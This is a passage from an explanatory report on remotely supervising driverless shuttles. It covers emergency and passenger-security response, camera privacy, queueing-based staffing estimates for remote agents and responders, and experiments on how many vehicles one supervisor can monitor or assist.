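Cameras allow a faster response. Rudin and colleagues want support staff to be able to spot health emergencies themselves and to tell responders the vehicle's exact location and how many people are aboard. Software could flag a passenger who is lying on the floor or hasn't moved for several minutes, including at the last stop. The agent would speak to the passenger and, if they didn't answer, decide whether to call an ambulance. Many of these alerts would be for sleeping passengers. An onboard attendant can check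 by touching the person's arm, but a remote agent may have to send an ambulance.

Suppose a passenger goes into cardiac arrest, the remote agent recognizes the collapse after one minute, and an ambulance takes eight more. The passenger would go nine minutes without treatment unless another passenger helped. The agent could connect the 911 dispatcher to the cabin speaker, and the dispatcher could talk the helper through chest compressions. The helper could also use a defibrillator if one was mounted in the cabin. Remote equipment can't give first aid to a passenger riding alone.

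The agent also has to choose where the shuttle waits. Stopping at once avoids carrying the patient farther from help, but an ambulance crew may be able to reach the next stop more easily. A badly placed vehicle can delay the crew. *When Stopping Fails* describes a driverless vehicle in Austin, Texas, that reportedly stalled in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until responders steered it away by hand.

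### One passenger threatens another

Attendants help prevent trouble by being there. Young and colleagues describe a human driver as a "neutral authority figure" between passengers who don't know each other. If one passenger threatens another, an attendant can speak up, stop the shuttle, open the doors and call the police. An attendant can't always stop an assault, but the aggressor has to take a third person into account.

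A remote agent can also speak up, save the video and call the police, but the victim first has to get the agent's attention, possibly while sitting next to the aggressor. Rudin and colleagues note that riders may ask for help through a phone app as well as through the vehicle's equipment. An app would let a passenger send a message without reaching for a button that everyone can see.

Passengers may also want to stop the shuttle. WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes an industry recommendation that driverless fleet vehicles let passengers command a controlled stop in an emergency. A controlled stop is better than an abrupt one because an abrupt stop could throw people from their seats. Young and colleagues propose a simpler button for a passenger who is uncomfortable and wants to get out as soon as possible. But stopping between stops might leave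 a threatened passenger alone with the aggressor on an empty road. The best place to get out is often the next lit stop with people around, so an agent should be able to choose the place.

Police may take several minutes to arrive, and a field responder without security training shouldn't be sent in their place. Until police arrive, the victim can only talk to a remote supervisor over the speaker and perhaps leave the shuttle if the door is open.

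Airport people movers, the driverless trains that run between terminals, carry strangers with no employee aboard. *Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Operations and Associated Passenger Communications*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), concludes that social norms help keep order in large unattended vehicles, but that there is little precedent for strangers sharing small ones. An airport train usually carries a crowd and stops every few minutes at a station with staff and police nearby, while a shuttle at 11 p.m. may carry only two people.

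Young and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory, say the number of passengers matters because two strangers alone may be uncomfortable, whereas a third passenger brings some of the safety of a crowd. They add that strangers generally prefer to stay more than 10 feet apart. That is nearly impossible in a shuttle less than 16 feet long.

The elevator comparison made by Beep's chief executive has limits. Shuttle passengers may be together for much longer than elevator riders, whose trips typically last a minute or less, and they may have only the route in common rather than a building.

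A small driverless system at West Virginia University, in Morgantown, can take passengers directly to their destinations, but in off-peak hours the university ran it on a fixed route for personal security. Stopping at every station gave passengers regular chances to get out. Fixed-route shuttles already have this advantage, and an operator that switches to on-demand trips at night would lose it.

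### What riders say, and what they do

In some surveys about unattended vehicles, people say whether they would ride, and in others, passengers describe how a ride felt. A few sources record people actually riding without staff.

Dong, DiScenna and Guerra (2019), in *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses*, asked 891 members of the University of Pennsylvania's transit pass program whether they would ride a driverless bus. Two-thirds said they would ride with a transit employee aboard to monitor the bus and help customers, but only 13% would ride without one. Men and people aged 18 to 34 were more willing than women and older people. The survey is the clearest comparison of attended and unattended service, but it measured stated willingness, and most respondents had probably never ridden a driverless bus.

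*Passenger's subjective traffic safety, in-vehicle security and emergency management* (Salonen, 2018) surveyed passengers of a driverless shuttle in Finland. Sixty-four percent rated their sense of security on board as worse or much worse than on a conventional bus, and women rated it significantly lower than men did. The problem was other people rather than the driving, since Salonen concluded that traffic safety was not a barrier to wider use.

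In a later Finnish study, however, women and men did not differ significantly in how they rated personal security, traffic safety or the handling of emergencies, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Pioneering study explores passengers' experiences of self-driving cars in winter conditions*. The study covered a shuttle in Helsinki and an autonomous car in Lapland, with 141 people surveyed and 70 interviewed.

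The evidence on time of day is also mixed. Flohr, Schuß and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Passengers' Information Needs on Fellow Travelers*, gave 12 women and 12 men four simulated rides in a shared driverless vehicle, two by day and two by night. Participants rated the day rides more pleasant (7.6 versus 6.8 on a 10-point scale), but their scores for security concerns did not differ meaningfully between day and night.

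In the interviews, however, nine of the 12 women raised concerns about sharing a ride with unknown men and said they would rather share with women at night. Seven of the men were also uneasy about riding with other men. Yet the women rated the service as more useful than the men did and were more inclined to use it. The other passengers in this study were represented only by names, pictures and sounds, so the security scores may understate how uneasy people would feel beside a real stranger.

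In the Salzburg trial, a researcher played an unpleasant passenger who sat too close, played loud music and waved his arms. Across all the test rides, 73% of participants' answers about how safe they felt were "very safe" and 27% were "safe." Because the participants actually rode without staff, their answers are better evidence than responses to a hypothetical question. But they had volunteered, only three of the 16 were women, and each ride lasted about 90 seconds on a track where they knew a control room was supervising them. The trial can't show how safe a woman would feel traveling home at midnight with a man who was really behaving this way.

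People also ride without staff in ordinary service. Young and colleagues report that Waymo was providing 250,000 paid robotaxi trips a week by April 2025, so many people are willing to ride without a driver. But robotaxi customers normally hire the whole car and choose who rides with them. METRO Magazine describes fully autonomous EasyMile shuttles on a French industrial site, where a remote supervisor can speak to passengers at any time. Those passengers are employees of the same company.

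Dong and colleagues' 13% is therefore probably too low as a forecast of ridership once a service is familiar, and the Salzburg result is too favorable. None of these studies measured who stopped riding after an attendant was removed. Total daytime ridership could hold steady even if the passengers who felt least safe stopped riding, so an operator could compare evening ridership among women and older people before and after the change, and compare that trend with one on a similar route that kept its attendants.

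### The privacy cost of watching the cabin

A remote agent can't see a fall, a collapse or a threat if the cabin camera is off. Leaving it on means recording every passenger, though almost none of them will ever need help. On a fixed route, the footage can show who travels together, when they travel and who gets off at the clinic. Recording sound also captures their conversations. Stored recordings can be stolen, misused by staff or requested by police. A passenger who has no other way to travel can't meaningfully refuse to be recorded.

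Flohr and colleagues tested a display that showed passengers the name, age, photograph and destination of each person getting on. Fifteen of the 24 participants preferred having this information, mostly because it made them feel more secure, but ten cited privacy as a reason not to have it. One man worried that drunk passengers might harass a young woman whose name the display had just shown. Sharing names and destinations among strangers can put some passengers at risk even if it reassures others, so it seems a poor replacement for an attendant.

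The Salzburg control room always received the shuttle's position, speed, door status and error messages, but staff could switch on cabin video and sound only when needed. This protects privacy better than constant viewing, but staff need something to prompt them to look.

Young and colleagues suggest conspicuous monitoring, with notices that passengers are being watched. The notices may deter some people, but they would be misleading if the camera only recorded and no agent was likely to look at the footage until the next day. A passenger might board an almost empty shuttle at night because they believe someone is watching.

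A reasonable compromise would be to process video on the shuttle and send it to an agent only after a hard stop, a call for help or a sign that someone has collapsed. A light could show when an agent is watching, and the operator could delete routine footage within days. This should catch many falls and some collapses. It would be much worse at catching threats, because one passenger quietly threatening another may look like an ordinary conversation to both the software and a remote agent.

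## How many remote staff does a fleet need?

An operator can estimate how many remote agents it needs on duty from how often its shuttles send help requests and how long each request keeps an agent busy. It also has to work out how many employees it needs to keep those positions staffed, and who else must be on duty with the agents.

### Workload and waiting time

The basic formula is:

Workload = vehicles in service × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

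The average number of agents busy at any moment is the number of shuttles, times the requests each makes per hour, times the hours each request takes. If 14 shuttles each make 0.5 requests an hour, and each request takes three minutes (0.05 hours), the average is 14 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.35 agents, or 21 minutes of work per hour.

These rates are hypothetical, but the request rate is within the range of attendant takeover rates on real services. The Loop's shuttles averaged about 0.34 takeovers per service hour. The Charlotte shuttle's rate was almost 0.9 per hour of driving, assuming one takeover every seven miles at 6 mph.

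One agent can easily do 21 minutes of work in an hour, but some shuttles would still have to wait because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Two may come within a minute of each other, followed by none for half an hour. Call centers estimate such waits with the Erlang C formula, named after A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. If the workload is a and there are c agents, the chance that a request has to wait is:

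B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

With one agent, the formula reduces to a, so there is a 35% chance that the agent is busy when a request arrives. With two agents, B is 0.074, and the chance of waiting is 0.074 ÷ (1 + 0.35 + 0.074), or about 5%.

The average wait is the chance of waiting times the handling time h, divided by c − a. For one agent, that is 0.35 × 180 ÷ 0.65, or 97 seconds. The share of requests that wait longer than a time t is the chance of waiting times e^(−(c − a)t/h). With one agent, 31% of requests wait more than 30 seconds.

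The average wait is 97 seconds, but about 65% of requests get an agent immediately, and the rest wait more than four and a half minutes on average. A second agent would cut the average wait to 6 seconds and the share of requests waiting more than 30 seconds to about 4%. A third would reduce that share to 0.4%, but each agent would then be busy only 12% of the time.

Erlang C gives accurate results only if requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Handling times must also follow an exponential distribution, in which most are fairly short and a few are much longer. Agents must take requests in the order they arrive, any agent must be able to handle any request, and every request must wait until an agent answers it.

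Shuttle services will break some of these conditions. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, give the example of a fallen tree, which may trigger help requests from several vehicles in a row. Erlang C underestimates the waits when requests arrive together like this. Demand also changes during the day, so an operator should use the request rate for its busiest hour.

The formula sometimes overestimates the wait. Waymo said in its reply to Markey that its ADS resolves the vast majority of its own requests before an agent answers. A shuttle waiting behind a van may cancel its request when the van leaves.

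### Request rate and handling time

Doubling the request rate and doubling the handling time both double the workload, but they affect waiting times differently. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the fleet of 14. Each cell gives the share of requests that wait more than 30 seconds, followed by the average wait.

| Requests per shuttle-hour | Handling time | Workload | One agent | Two agents |
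|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 min | 0.35 | 31%; 97 s | 4%; 6 s |
| 1 | 3 min | 0.70 | 67%; 7 min | 15%; 25 s |
| 0.5 | 6 min | 0.70 | 68%; 14 min | 16%; 50 s |
| 0.25 | 3 min | 0.175 | 15%; 38 s | 1%; 1 s |
| 0.5 | 1.5 min | 0.175 | 13%; 19 s | 1%; under 1 s |

For the same workload, the average wait is proportional to the handling time. A shuttle that finds every agent busy has to wait for one to finish, which takes twice as long if requests last six minutes instead of three. Halving the handling time therefore shortens waits more than halving the request rate does.

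Handling time is also the harder input to guess. In the delivery van example, the agent was busy for about 30 seconds. If every request were that short, the workload would be only 0.06, and with one agent only 2% of requests would wait more than 30 seconds. If requests averaged 10 minutes, the workload would be 1.17, so one agent could never catch up, and even with two agents the average wait would be about five minutes.

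A few very long requests can cause most of the waiting, so the average handling time alone isn't enough to set staffing. Suppose 90% of requests take one minute and the other 10%, such as a passenger's fall or a minor collision, take 21 minutes. The average is still three minutes and the workload is still 0.35, but the average wait with a single agent rises from 97 seconds to about four minutes, according to the standard formula for a single-server queue. An operator should therefore record the full range of handling times and consider giving long incidents to a supervisor or a separate agent.

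Waymo does something similar. A senior event response team handles collisions, the police and towing, while other agents deal with short requests.

### Assigned vehicles or a shared queue

Rudin and colleagues describe two main ways to divide requests among agents. Under assignment-based allocation, each agent answers all requests from a fixed set of vehicles. Under queue-based allocation, the next available agent takes the next request from any vehicle.

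Suppose two agents cover the 14 shuttles. If each is assigned seven, 15% of requests wait more than 30 seconds and the average wait is 38 seconds. If the agents share a queue, those figures fall to 4% and 6 seconds, because a shuttle no longer has to wait for its own agent while the other is idle.

An assigned agent may help faster because they have followed the shuttle and know the street. In this example, that familiarity would have to save about 23 seconds per request to make up for the longer wait. It couldn't save that much in the van example, where the agent took only 15 seconds to study the scene and answer. It might save enough time in a complicated incident that would take a new agent several minutes to understand.

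Rudin and colleagues conclude that assigning agents to specific vehicles requires more staff for a given fleet, and that the number of staff grows in proportion to the fleet. They also warn that assigned agents may become less alert when little is happening. With a shared queue, fewer agents can cover more vehicles, but they watch each vehicle less actively.

The workload formula counts only requests, so it leaves out time spent watching vehicles. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a separate team may handle interactions that an agent has to start. An operator that promises continuous watching has to add posts for it, and the number depends on how many vehicles one person can follow at once.

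Waymo and Tesla both use shared queues. Tesla's reply to Markey describes agents who monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns them to it. Waymo matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of task. Certification probably improves the answers, but it reduces the benefit of sharing a queue, since an idle agent without the right certificate can't help.

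A hybrid system gives each small team of agents its own set of vehicles, and the team shares a queue of requests from them. This could suit a company running shuttles in several cities, because each team would get to know its city's streets. But small teams bring back some of the waiting that a single queue shared by all agents avoids. The company could reduce this waiting by passing requests to another city's team when the local agents are busy.

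### From posts to people

The number of employees each post needs is the weekly service hours divided by the productive hours each employee works in an average week. If shuttles run 12 hours a day, five days a week, and each employee works 33 productive hours, each post needs 60 ÷ 33, or 1.8 people. The two agent posts in the example therefore need 3.6 people, which means four employees or some part-time staff.

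Thirty-three hours is probably slightly optimistic. May Mobility told Markey that its remote agents work 6 hours and 55 minutes per shift, not counting breaks. Five shifts provide about 34.6 hours. The average would reach 33 only if leave, sickness and training took up less than 5% of that time. If they took up 13%, the average would be about 30 hours, and each post would need two people.

Other companies schedule their agents differently. Tesla's shifts typically include 7.5 hours of active work. At Aurora, whose trucks run day and night, Interiano describes 12-hour shifts, with four days of work one week and three the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so a post staffed around the clock needs four people before allowing for breaks and leave. If each person worked 33 productive hours a week, it would need about five.

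Breaks also reduce the number of agents available during a shift. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a 30-minute lunch, for a total of 80 minutes per shift. If two agents on that schedule covered for each other, one of them would be working alone for almost a third of the shift, and during that time 31% of requests in the example service would wait more than 30 seconds. To keep two agents available, someone else trained to answer requests, such as the supervisor, would have to cover the breaks.

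Rudin and colleagues recommend floating staff who can move between teams when demand rises or an incident occurs. They cite a nursing team at UCLA Health that cross-trains its members to work in several departments. A large command center could also use floating staff to cover breaks and sickness. In a small one, a single floating employee might make up a quarter of the people on duty.

Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are and, if there is a shortage, can call in more agents, transfer requests to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A shuttle operator could also take vehicles out of service, but passengers expecting a shuttle every 10 minutes would have to wait longer.

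### The minimum crew

The remote agents work alongside passenger support staff, field responders and a supervisor, who handles escalations and checks the agents' work. Rudin and colleagues argue that operators should set staffing ratios for every role, although most discussion concerns only remote assistance.

The following table estimates the crew for one site open 60 hours a week. It uses the earlier request rate and handling time, with no more than 5% of requests waiting over 30 seconds for an agent. It assumes that one request in 20 needs a responder to visit and that each visit takes 30 minutes, including 10 minutes of travel.

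| Posts | 4 shuttles | 14 shuttles | 28 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote agents | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Supervisor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field responders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total posts | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| People, at 1.8 per post | 9 | 9 | 13 |

The service with four shuttles needs as many remote staff as the one with 14. A single agent would be busy only 10% of the time, but 9% of requests would wait more than 30 seconds, which narrowly misses the target. Even if the service accepted slightly longer waits, it would need a second person to cover the agent's breaks and sick days.

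Larger fleets use their agents more efficiently because some shuttles tend to be busy while others are quiet. Under the same assumptions, 56 shuttles would need four agents and 140 would need seven. The supervision ratio would rise from two shuttles per agent in the smallest fleet to 20 in the largest, even though each shuttle needed help just as often. A large company's high ratio is therefore not a good guide for a town planning to run four shuttles.

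A small service could staff four posts instead of five if its remote agents also answered passenger calls. But an agent comforting an injured passenger would be unavailable to other shuttles, so the operator would have to include these calls in the agents' workload.

The town could also buy remote supervision from a company that serves several towns. Its four shuttles would then share agents with many other shuttles, and the town might pay for only part of a post. It would still need its own field responders.

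Responders spend much of their time traveling, and adding more of them shortens the trips only if they are posted at different points along the route. With 14 shuttles and one responder, a stranded shuttle would wait an average of about six minutes for the responder to become free, then another 10 for the responder to arrive. A second responder at the same depot would nearly eliminate the six-minute wait, but the trip would still take 10 minutes.

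The table leaves out passengers who need help with a ramp. At the rate recorded on the Loop, a fleet of 14 shuttles would need a ramp about once every four hours. If a responder had to deploy it each time, the number of visits would increase by about two-thirds. Some riders would need a second visit at their destination.

A fleet spread over a wide area can need many more responders. If the 14 shuttles ran in seven towns, two in each, and the towns were too far apart to share responders, the operator would need seven responder posts instead of one. Staffing those posts alone would take about 13 people, though the command center would still need only two agents. An operator might share responders with a local bus depot or towing company if they could arrive quickly and knew how to move the shuttle safely.

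### Published staffing models

Published models mostly concern large fleets of cars or trucks. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) models a system in which one disengagement creates work for many remote operators at once. As a car approaches a difficult situation, software simulates many ways the situation might develop and sends each to a different operator, so the car has a set of human answers ready before it needs one. The paper calls this look-ahead assistance.

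The tasks from each disengagement arrive as a batch. Daw and colleagues tested batches of about 100, 250 and 500 tasks, with an average of one minute per task. They staffed the center so that there was a 0.1% chance of all the operators being busy. They assumed that each robotaxi drove 70,000 miles a year, like a New York taxi, and disengaged once every 5,205 miles, the rate the robotaxi developer GM Cruise reported for its 2018 tests in San Francisco.

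The researchers increased the fleet to 1,000 robotaxis. At that size, even the largest batches required no more than one operator per vehicle, and smaller batches required far fewer. They concluded that remote support was already more efficient than putting a safety driver in each car.

The model also shows how much batches increase the number of operators needed. Assuming the evening shift lasted 12 hours, 1,000 robotaxis would disengage only about twice an hour in total. With batches of 500, about 16 operators would be working on average, but the center would need hundreds available when a batch arrived. The number of operators needed doubles when the batch size doubles, but it less than doubles when the number of disengagements doubles, because operators can work on different batches at different times.

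A shuttle service that sends each request to one agent does not need to staff for batches of 500. The result is more relevant when a power failure or storm stops many shuttles at once. Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as simply a higher request rate always leads to too few staff.

The model's main weakness for planning a command center is that it uses disengagements to represent requests for help. Under the 12-hour assumption, each robotaxi would disengage about once every 520 hours, while attendants on the Loop took over about once every three hours. Different vehicles and roads explain some of the gap, but the two rates also measure different things.

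Disengagement reports miss many requests for remote assistance because the ADS stays in control while it receives help. Waymo's ADS, for example, may request more context even when it could confidently proceed. The reports also include events that a remote agent couldn't have helped with. According to Hampshire and colleagues, sudden events accounted for 53.5% of GM Cruise's disengagements in 2018, and a remote driver would respond too slowly to handle them.

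The number of requests also depends on design choices, such as whether a vehicle needs permission to cross a center line. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman explains that requesting help too often costs money and can delay trips, while requesting it too rarely may lead the vehicle to do something dangerous. He warns that tracking the number of requests can harm safety if staff are pressured to reduce it.

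Hampshire and colleagues, who include all three developers of the batch model, used more familiar formulas to estimate staffing for US cities. They assumed that driverless cars made up 10% of the fleet, disengaged once every 11,000 miles and needed 10 minutes of help each time. Their main model uses a related formula called Erlang B, in which a request is dropped immediately if all the remote drivers are busy. Allowing this to happen to 0.1% of requests, they estimated that New York would need 103 remote drivers at peak times and Buffalo 13.

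The results depend heavily on the service target. To keep the average wait to 20 seconds among vehicles that have to wait, New York would need 108 remote drivers and Buffalo would need 35. With a 10-minute handling time, that target requires 30 more people in any city than the average workload would occupy, which is a small addition for New York but a large one for Buffalo. A small shuttle service could also have far too many agents if it copied a target from a large center.

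Clustered requests also affect small centers more. When Hampshire and colleagues made the variation in demand four times as large as the standard model assumes, the staffing estimate rose 20% for New York, from 102 to 122, and 50% for Buffalo, from 12 to 18.

The paper's best-known result is that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers. This figure is based on the miles an average American drives in a year, and most private cars are parked at any given time, so it isn't a supervision ratio. It also depends on the same disengagement reports. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) presents another model of how many remote operators are needed, again for large fleets.

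Remote driving needs far more staff than remote supervision. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland. Operators drove each truck remotely for its entire trip and switched to another truck while the first was loading or unloading. Trucks ready to leave joined a shared queue.

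The trucks needed 0.6 operators each to avoid delays. With 0.5, they waited an average of 4 to 10 minutes, and the day's work took 5% to 10% longer. With 0.3 operators per truck on a nine-hour shift, the average wait in the queue was about 85 minutes.

The workload formula explains most of this result. The average tour lasted 7.4 hours, including 3.7 hours of driving, so each truck kept an operator busy about half the time. Queues, rest breaks and handovers explain the remainder of the result. A shuttle driven remotely for most of its route would need similar staffing, while one that needed only brief approvals could share an agent with many others.

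### What current fleets reveal

More recent figures come from robotaxi companies, but none of the developers that replied to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey disclosed the request rate that the workload formula needs. Motional disclosed only that help getting around unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. This suggests that the ADS has improved at that task, but without the total number of interactions, it doesn't show how much work remains for the agents.

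Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the fleet total includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair. Together, the cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If they averaged 15 mph in service, about 1,600 were on the road at once, or about 23 per agent.

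This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't show how often the cars needed help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer one request for every three miles driven. If the agents were idle most of the time, the rate could be far lower. Waymo also told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen substantially over time, so even an accurate ratio would soon be out of date.

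A shuttle operator can measure how often its shuttles need remote help before removing attendants. For several months, attendants could leave every non-urgent problem to the command center and step in only for safety or if the remote agent failed. The operator would log each request, how long the shuttle waited, how long the agent was busy and whether someone had to do something by hand. It would need data from winter and crowded events as well as ordinary weekdays.

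A shuttle operator could then test the staffing level directly. Rudin and colleagues describe gradually increasing the number of vehicles per agent until failures appear, then setting the ratio near that limit. US aviation regulators similarly let a commercial drone company propose its own ratio and demonstrate that it works in the full range of operating conditions. If attendants were still aboard during the test, the shuttle operator could find out where its command center starts to fail without stranding passengers.

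## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

An agent who only answers requests can cover far more vehicles than one who has to watch them. In a British experiment, people watching simulated vehicles did best with five to seven. In a German experiment, people who had to guide several vehicles at once coped reasonably well with up to three.

The workload formula doesn't account for either limit. If one agent covers 14 shuttles and is busy for 21 minutes an hour, the formula counts the other 39 minutes as spare. It also uses the same time per request even when the agent is tired or has just come from another problem, and it counts a wrong answer as a finished request.

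### Why a short queue isn't enough

Calculations based only on time can produce very high ratios of vehicles to supervisors. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) assumes that a vehicle needs five minutes of help every 397 hours. At that rate, an agent who never paused could serve 4,764 vehicles. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) estimates that one supervisor could watch every highway merge made by 18 to 66 vehicles if the merges followed one another without gaps or delays. Nobody could work like that for a whole shift, because each merge would involve a different vehicle on a different road.

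A person needs time to build situation awareness, or an understanding of a scene that is good enough to act on. *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) uses a common model with three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a shuttle stops for a puddle that reflects nearby buildings. The remote agent has to see the puddle, realize that the apparent obstacle is a reflection and conclude that the road ahead is clear.

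In a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to understand a scene, Mutzenich (2022) considers it inevitable that they will have less situation awareness than someone in the vehicle. An earlier review, *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), recommends workstations that make operators feel more like they are inside the vehicle.

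Agents have to rebuild this understanding every time they switch vehicles. If an agent who watches five shuttles spends three minutes helping one, the other four may go unwatched during that time. Colley and colleagues cite a Japanese paper by Hashimoto, Wu and Sato (2022) on how many extra operators a group of vehicles needs when one of them requires a takeover.

Having too little to do is also a problem. The remote truck drivers Li and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep their eyes on the road even while the truck drove itself, but the researchers warn that such light work can lead to fatigue and inattention. Schrank and colleagues give an extreme example from the railways. In 2016, a train controller at Bad Aibling, Germany, was playing a game on his phone when two trains collided on a single-track line, killing 12 people.

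Agents may also stop checking what an ADS proposes if it is nearly always right. Suppose 99% of the paths it proposes are safe and an agent answers 25 requests per shift. The agent would see an unsafe path only about once every four shifts. An agent who had stopped checking would also answer faster, which would shorten the queue even though supervision had worsened.

### The German Aerospace Center's workstation tests

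Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have designed a workstation for remotely assisting public transport shuttles. In *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021) tested a clickable mock-up with 13 men who worked in German transit control centers, and analyzed the results from 12. The men took part by video call because of the pandemic and dealt with three problems, one at a time: a steering fault, a possible obstacle in front of a sensor and a suitcase stuck in a door.

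The men rated their workload as low, with averages between 3.5 and 6.0 on a scale whose midpoint was 11, but their ratings of their situation awareness were not significantly above the midpoint. Some wanted new requests highlighted or announced with a sound, and some wanted to know how many passengers were aboard. The test suggests that experienced controllers can follow the procedure, but it can't show how many shuttles they could handle, because they dealt with only one.

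Schrank and colleagues then built the full workstation, with seven screens, and tested it with 34 people aged 23 to 31. All had the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires for the job. The participants approved driving through the puddle, marked out a path around a parked vehicle and chose a new route around a closed road. They still helped only one shuttle at a time, but in some trials they also did a memory task meant to imitate the load of other work. Every five seconds they heard a digit and said whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that.

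| Average result | No memory task | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 6.4–7.6 s | 6.2–6.3 s | 5.9–6.2 s |
| Time to resolve it: puddle | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Time to resolve it: parked vehicle | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Time to resolve it: closed road | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

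With the harder memory task, people felt busier and less aware of the situation, but they accepted requests just as quickly. They took significantly longer to resolve requests than with the easier task, but not significantly longer than with no memory task. Everyone did the trials without a memory task first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown. A manager who tracked only response times could easily miss agents' declining awareness.

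The delivery van example also seems optimistic in allowing an agent 15 seconds to answer. In this test, accepting and resolving the parked-vehicle request took 58 seconds on average without a memory task, and the puddle request, which needed only approval, took about 40 seconds. Some of that time came from the length of the simulated scenes, and the participants were new to the job. Even a minute per request is well below the three-minute average used in the staffing estimates.

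Schrank and colleagues conclude that remote agents shouldn't also handle dispatching or general passenger communication. This counts against having agents answer passenger calls to save a staff position, which a service with four shuttles might want to do. It also complicates the suggestion by Rudin and colleagues to use breaks or side tasks to keep staff focused during long shifts. A side task should be something an agent can drop at once, such as filling in a maintenance log. The digit task was harder to put aside, so its results may overstate the effect of some side tasks.

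### Watching three to nine vehicles

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, notes that earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, partly because most studies mixed watching with helping. Bogg and Birrell therefore tested only watching. Twenty-four people monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. When a vehicle seemed to need help, they assigned it to an imaginary remote operator and went back to watching.

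Supervisors had the highest situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help that the vehicles didn't need.

Accounts of the results with nine vehicles conflict. The paper's abstract says people could handle a temporary surge to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance "dropped considerably." The abstract is probably more reliable, but a study of 24 people could miss a moderate decline. An operator would be wise to treat nine as a limit for short surges, not for a whole shift.

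People took 13 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a shuttle has already stopped but far too slow to replace an attendant who can press a stop button.

The experiment also couldn't test long periods of boredom. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a later paper on the same trials, reports that each vehicle presented a situation that might need help about once every 10 minutes, so a person watching five vehicles would see about 30 an hour. If five shuttles needed help only as often as attendants took over on the Loop, that person would see fewer than two an hour. Someone who can supervise seven busy vehicles for 15 minutes may not stay alert when supervising seven shuttles through a quiet evening.

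*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) proposes a similar division of work. A fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. If one person could monitor five to seven shuttles, a fleet of 14 would need two or three monitoring posts in addition to its two remote agents. At 1.8 people per post, continuous monitoring would add 3.6 to 5.4 employees to the nine in the earlier estimate.

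### Helping up to four vehicles at once

In Colley and colleagues' road works experiment, the 23 participants helped cars instead of watching them. They had two minutes to guide up to four cars by drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the car to follow or choosing from paths that the system proposed.

Average workload rose from 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Performance fell fastest when they had to draw paths and slowest when they chose from the system's proposals. The researchers suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate. They describe their results as a best case, since the participants were alert, aged 18 to 28 and worked without video delay. The participants also played video games for an average of 13 hours a week.

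Three simultaneous requests may come from a fleet of many more than three vehicles. In the example fleet of 14 shuttles, two or more requests would be open at once about 5% of the time if agents answered each one immediately. Four or more would be open at once for less than two minutes in a 60-hour week. One person could therefore help a fairly large fleet in ordinary conditions, but could quickly become overloaded if a storm or network failure stopped several shuttles at the same time.

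The layout of the screen matters too. Participants spent a few percent of their time looking at the list of requests. They had little reason to check it, since all the requests in a trial arrived together, but an agent in a real command center could miss a new one. A sound or vibration might help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that cues people could feel, alone or combined with visual ones, improved situation awareness without increasing workload, though this doesn't prove that an agent could supervise more vehicles.

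### Do people check what the machine tells them?

The Coventry trials offer some evidence on how much people rely on a vehicle's own reports. A colored border around each video showed the vehicle's status and turned amber after the vehicle had been stopped for 10 seconds. A text message gave the reason for the stop, and a timer showed how long it had lasted. Near the end of each trial, the researchers left one stopped vehicle's border unchanged.

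Without the amber border, people called for help more often, whether or not the vehicle needed it. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to miss more problems. They suggest that the border reassured people that the system had registered the stop. The border prevented unnecessary calls, but it also seems to have discouraged some useful ones.

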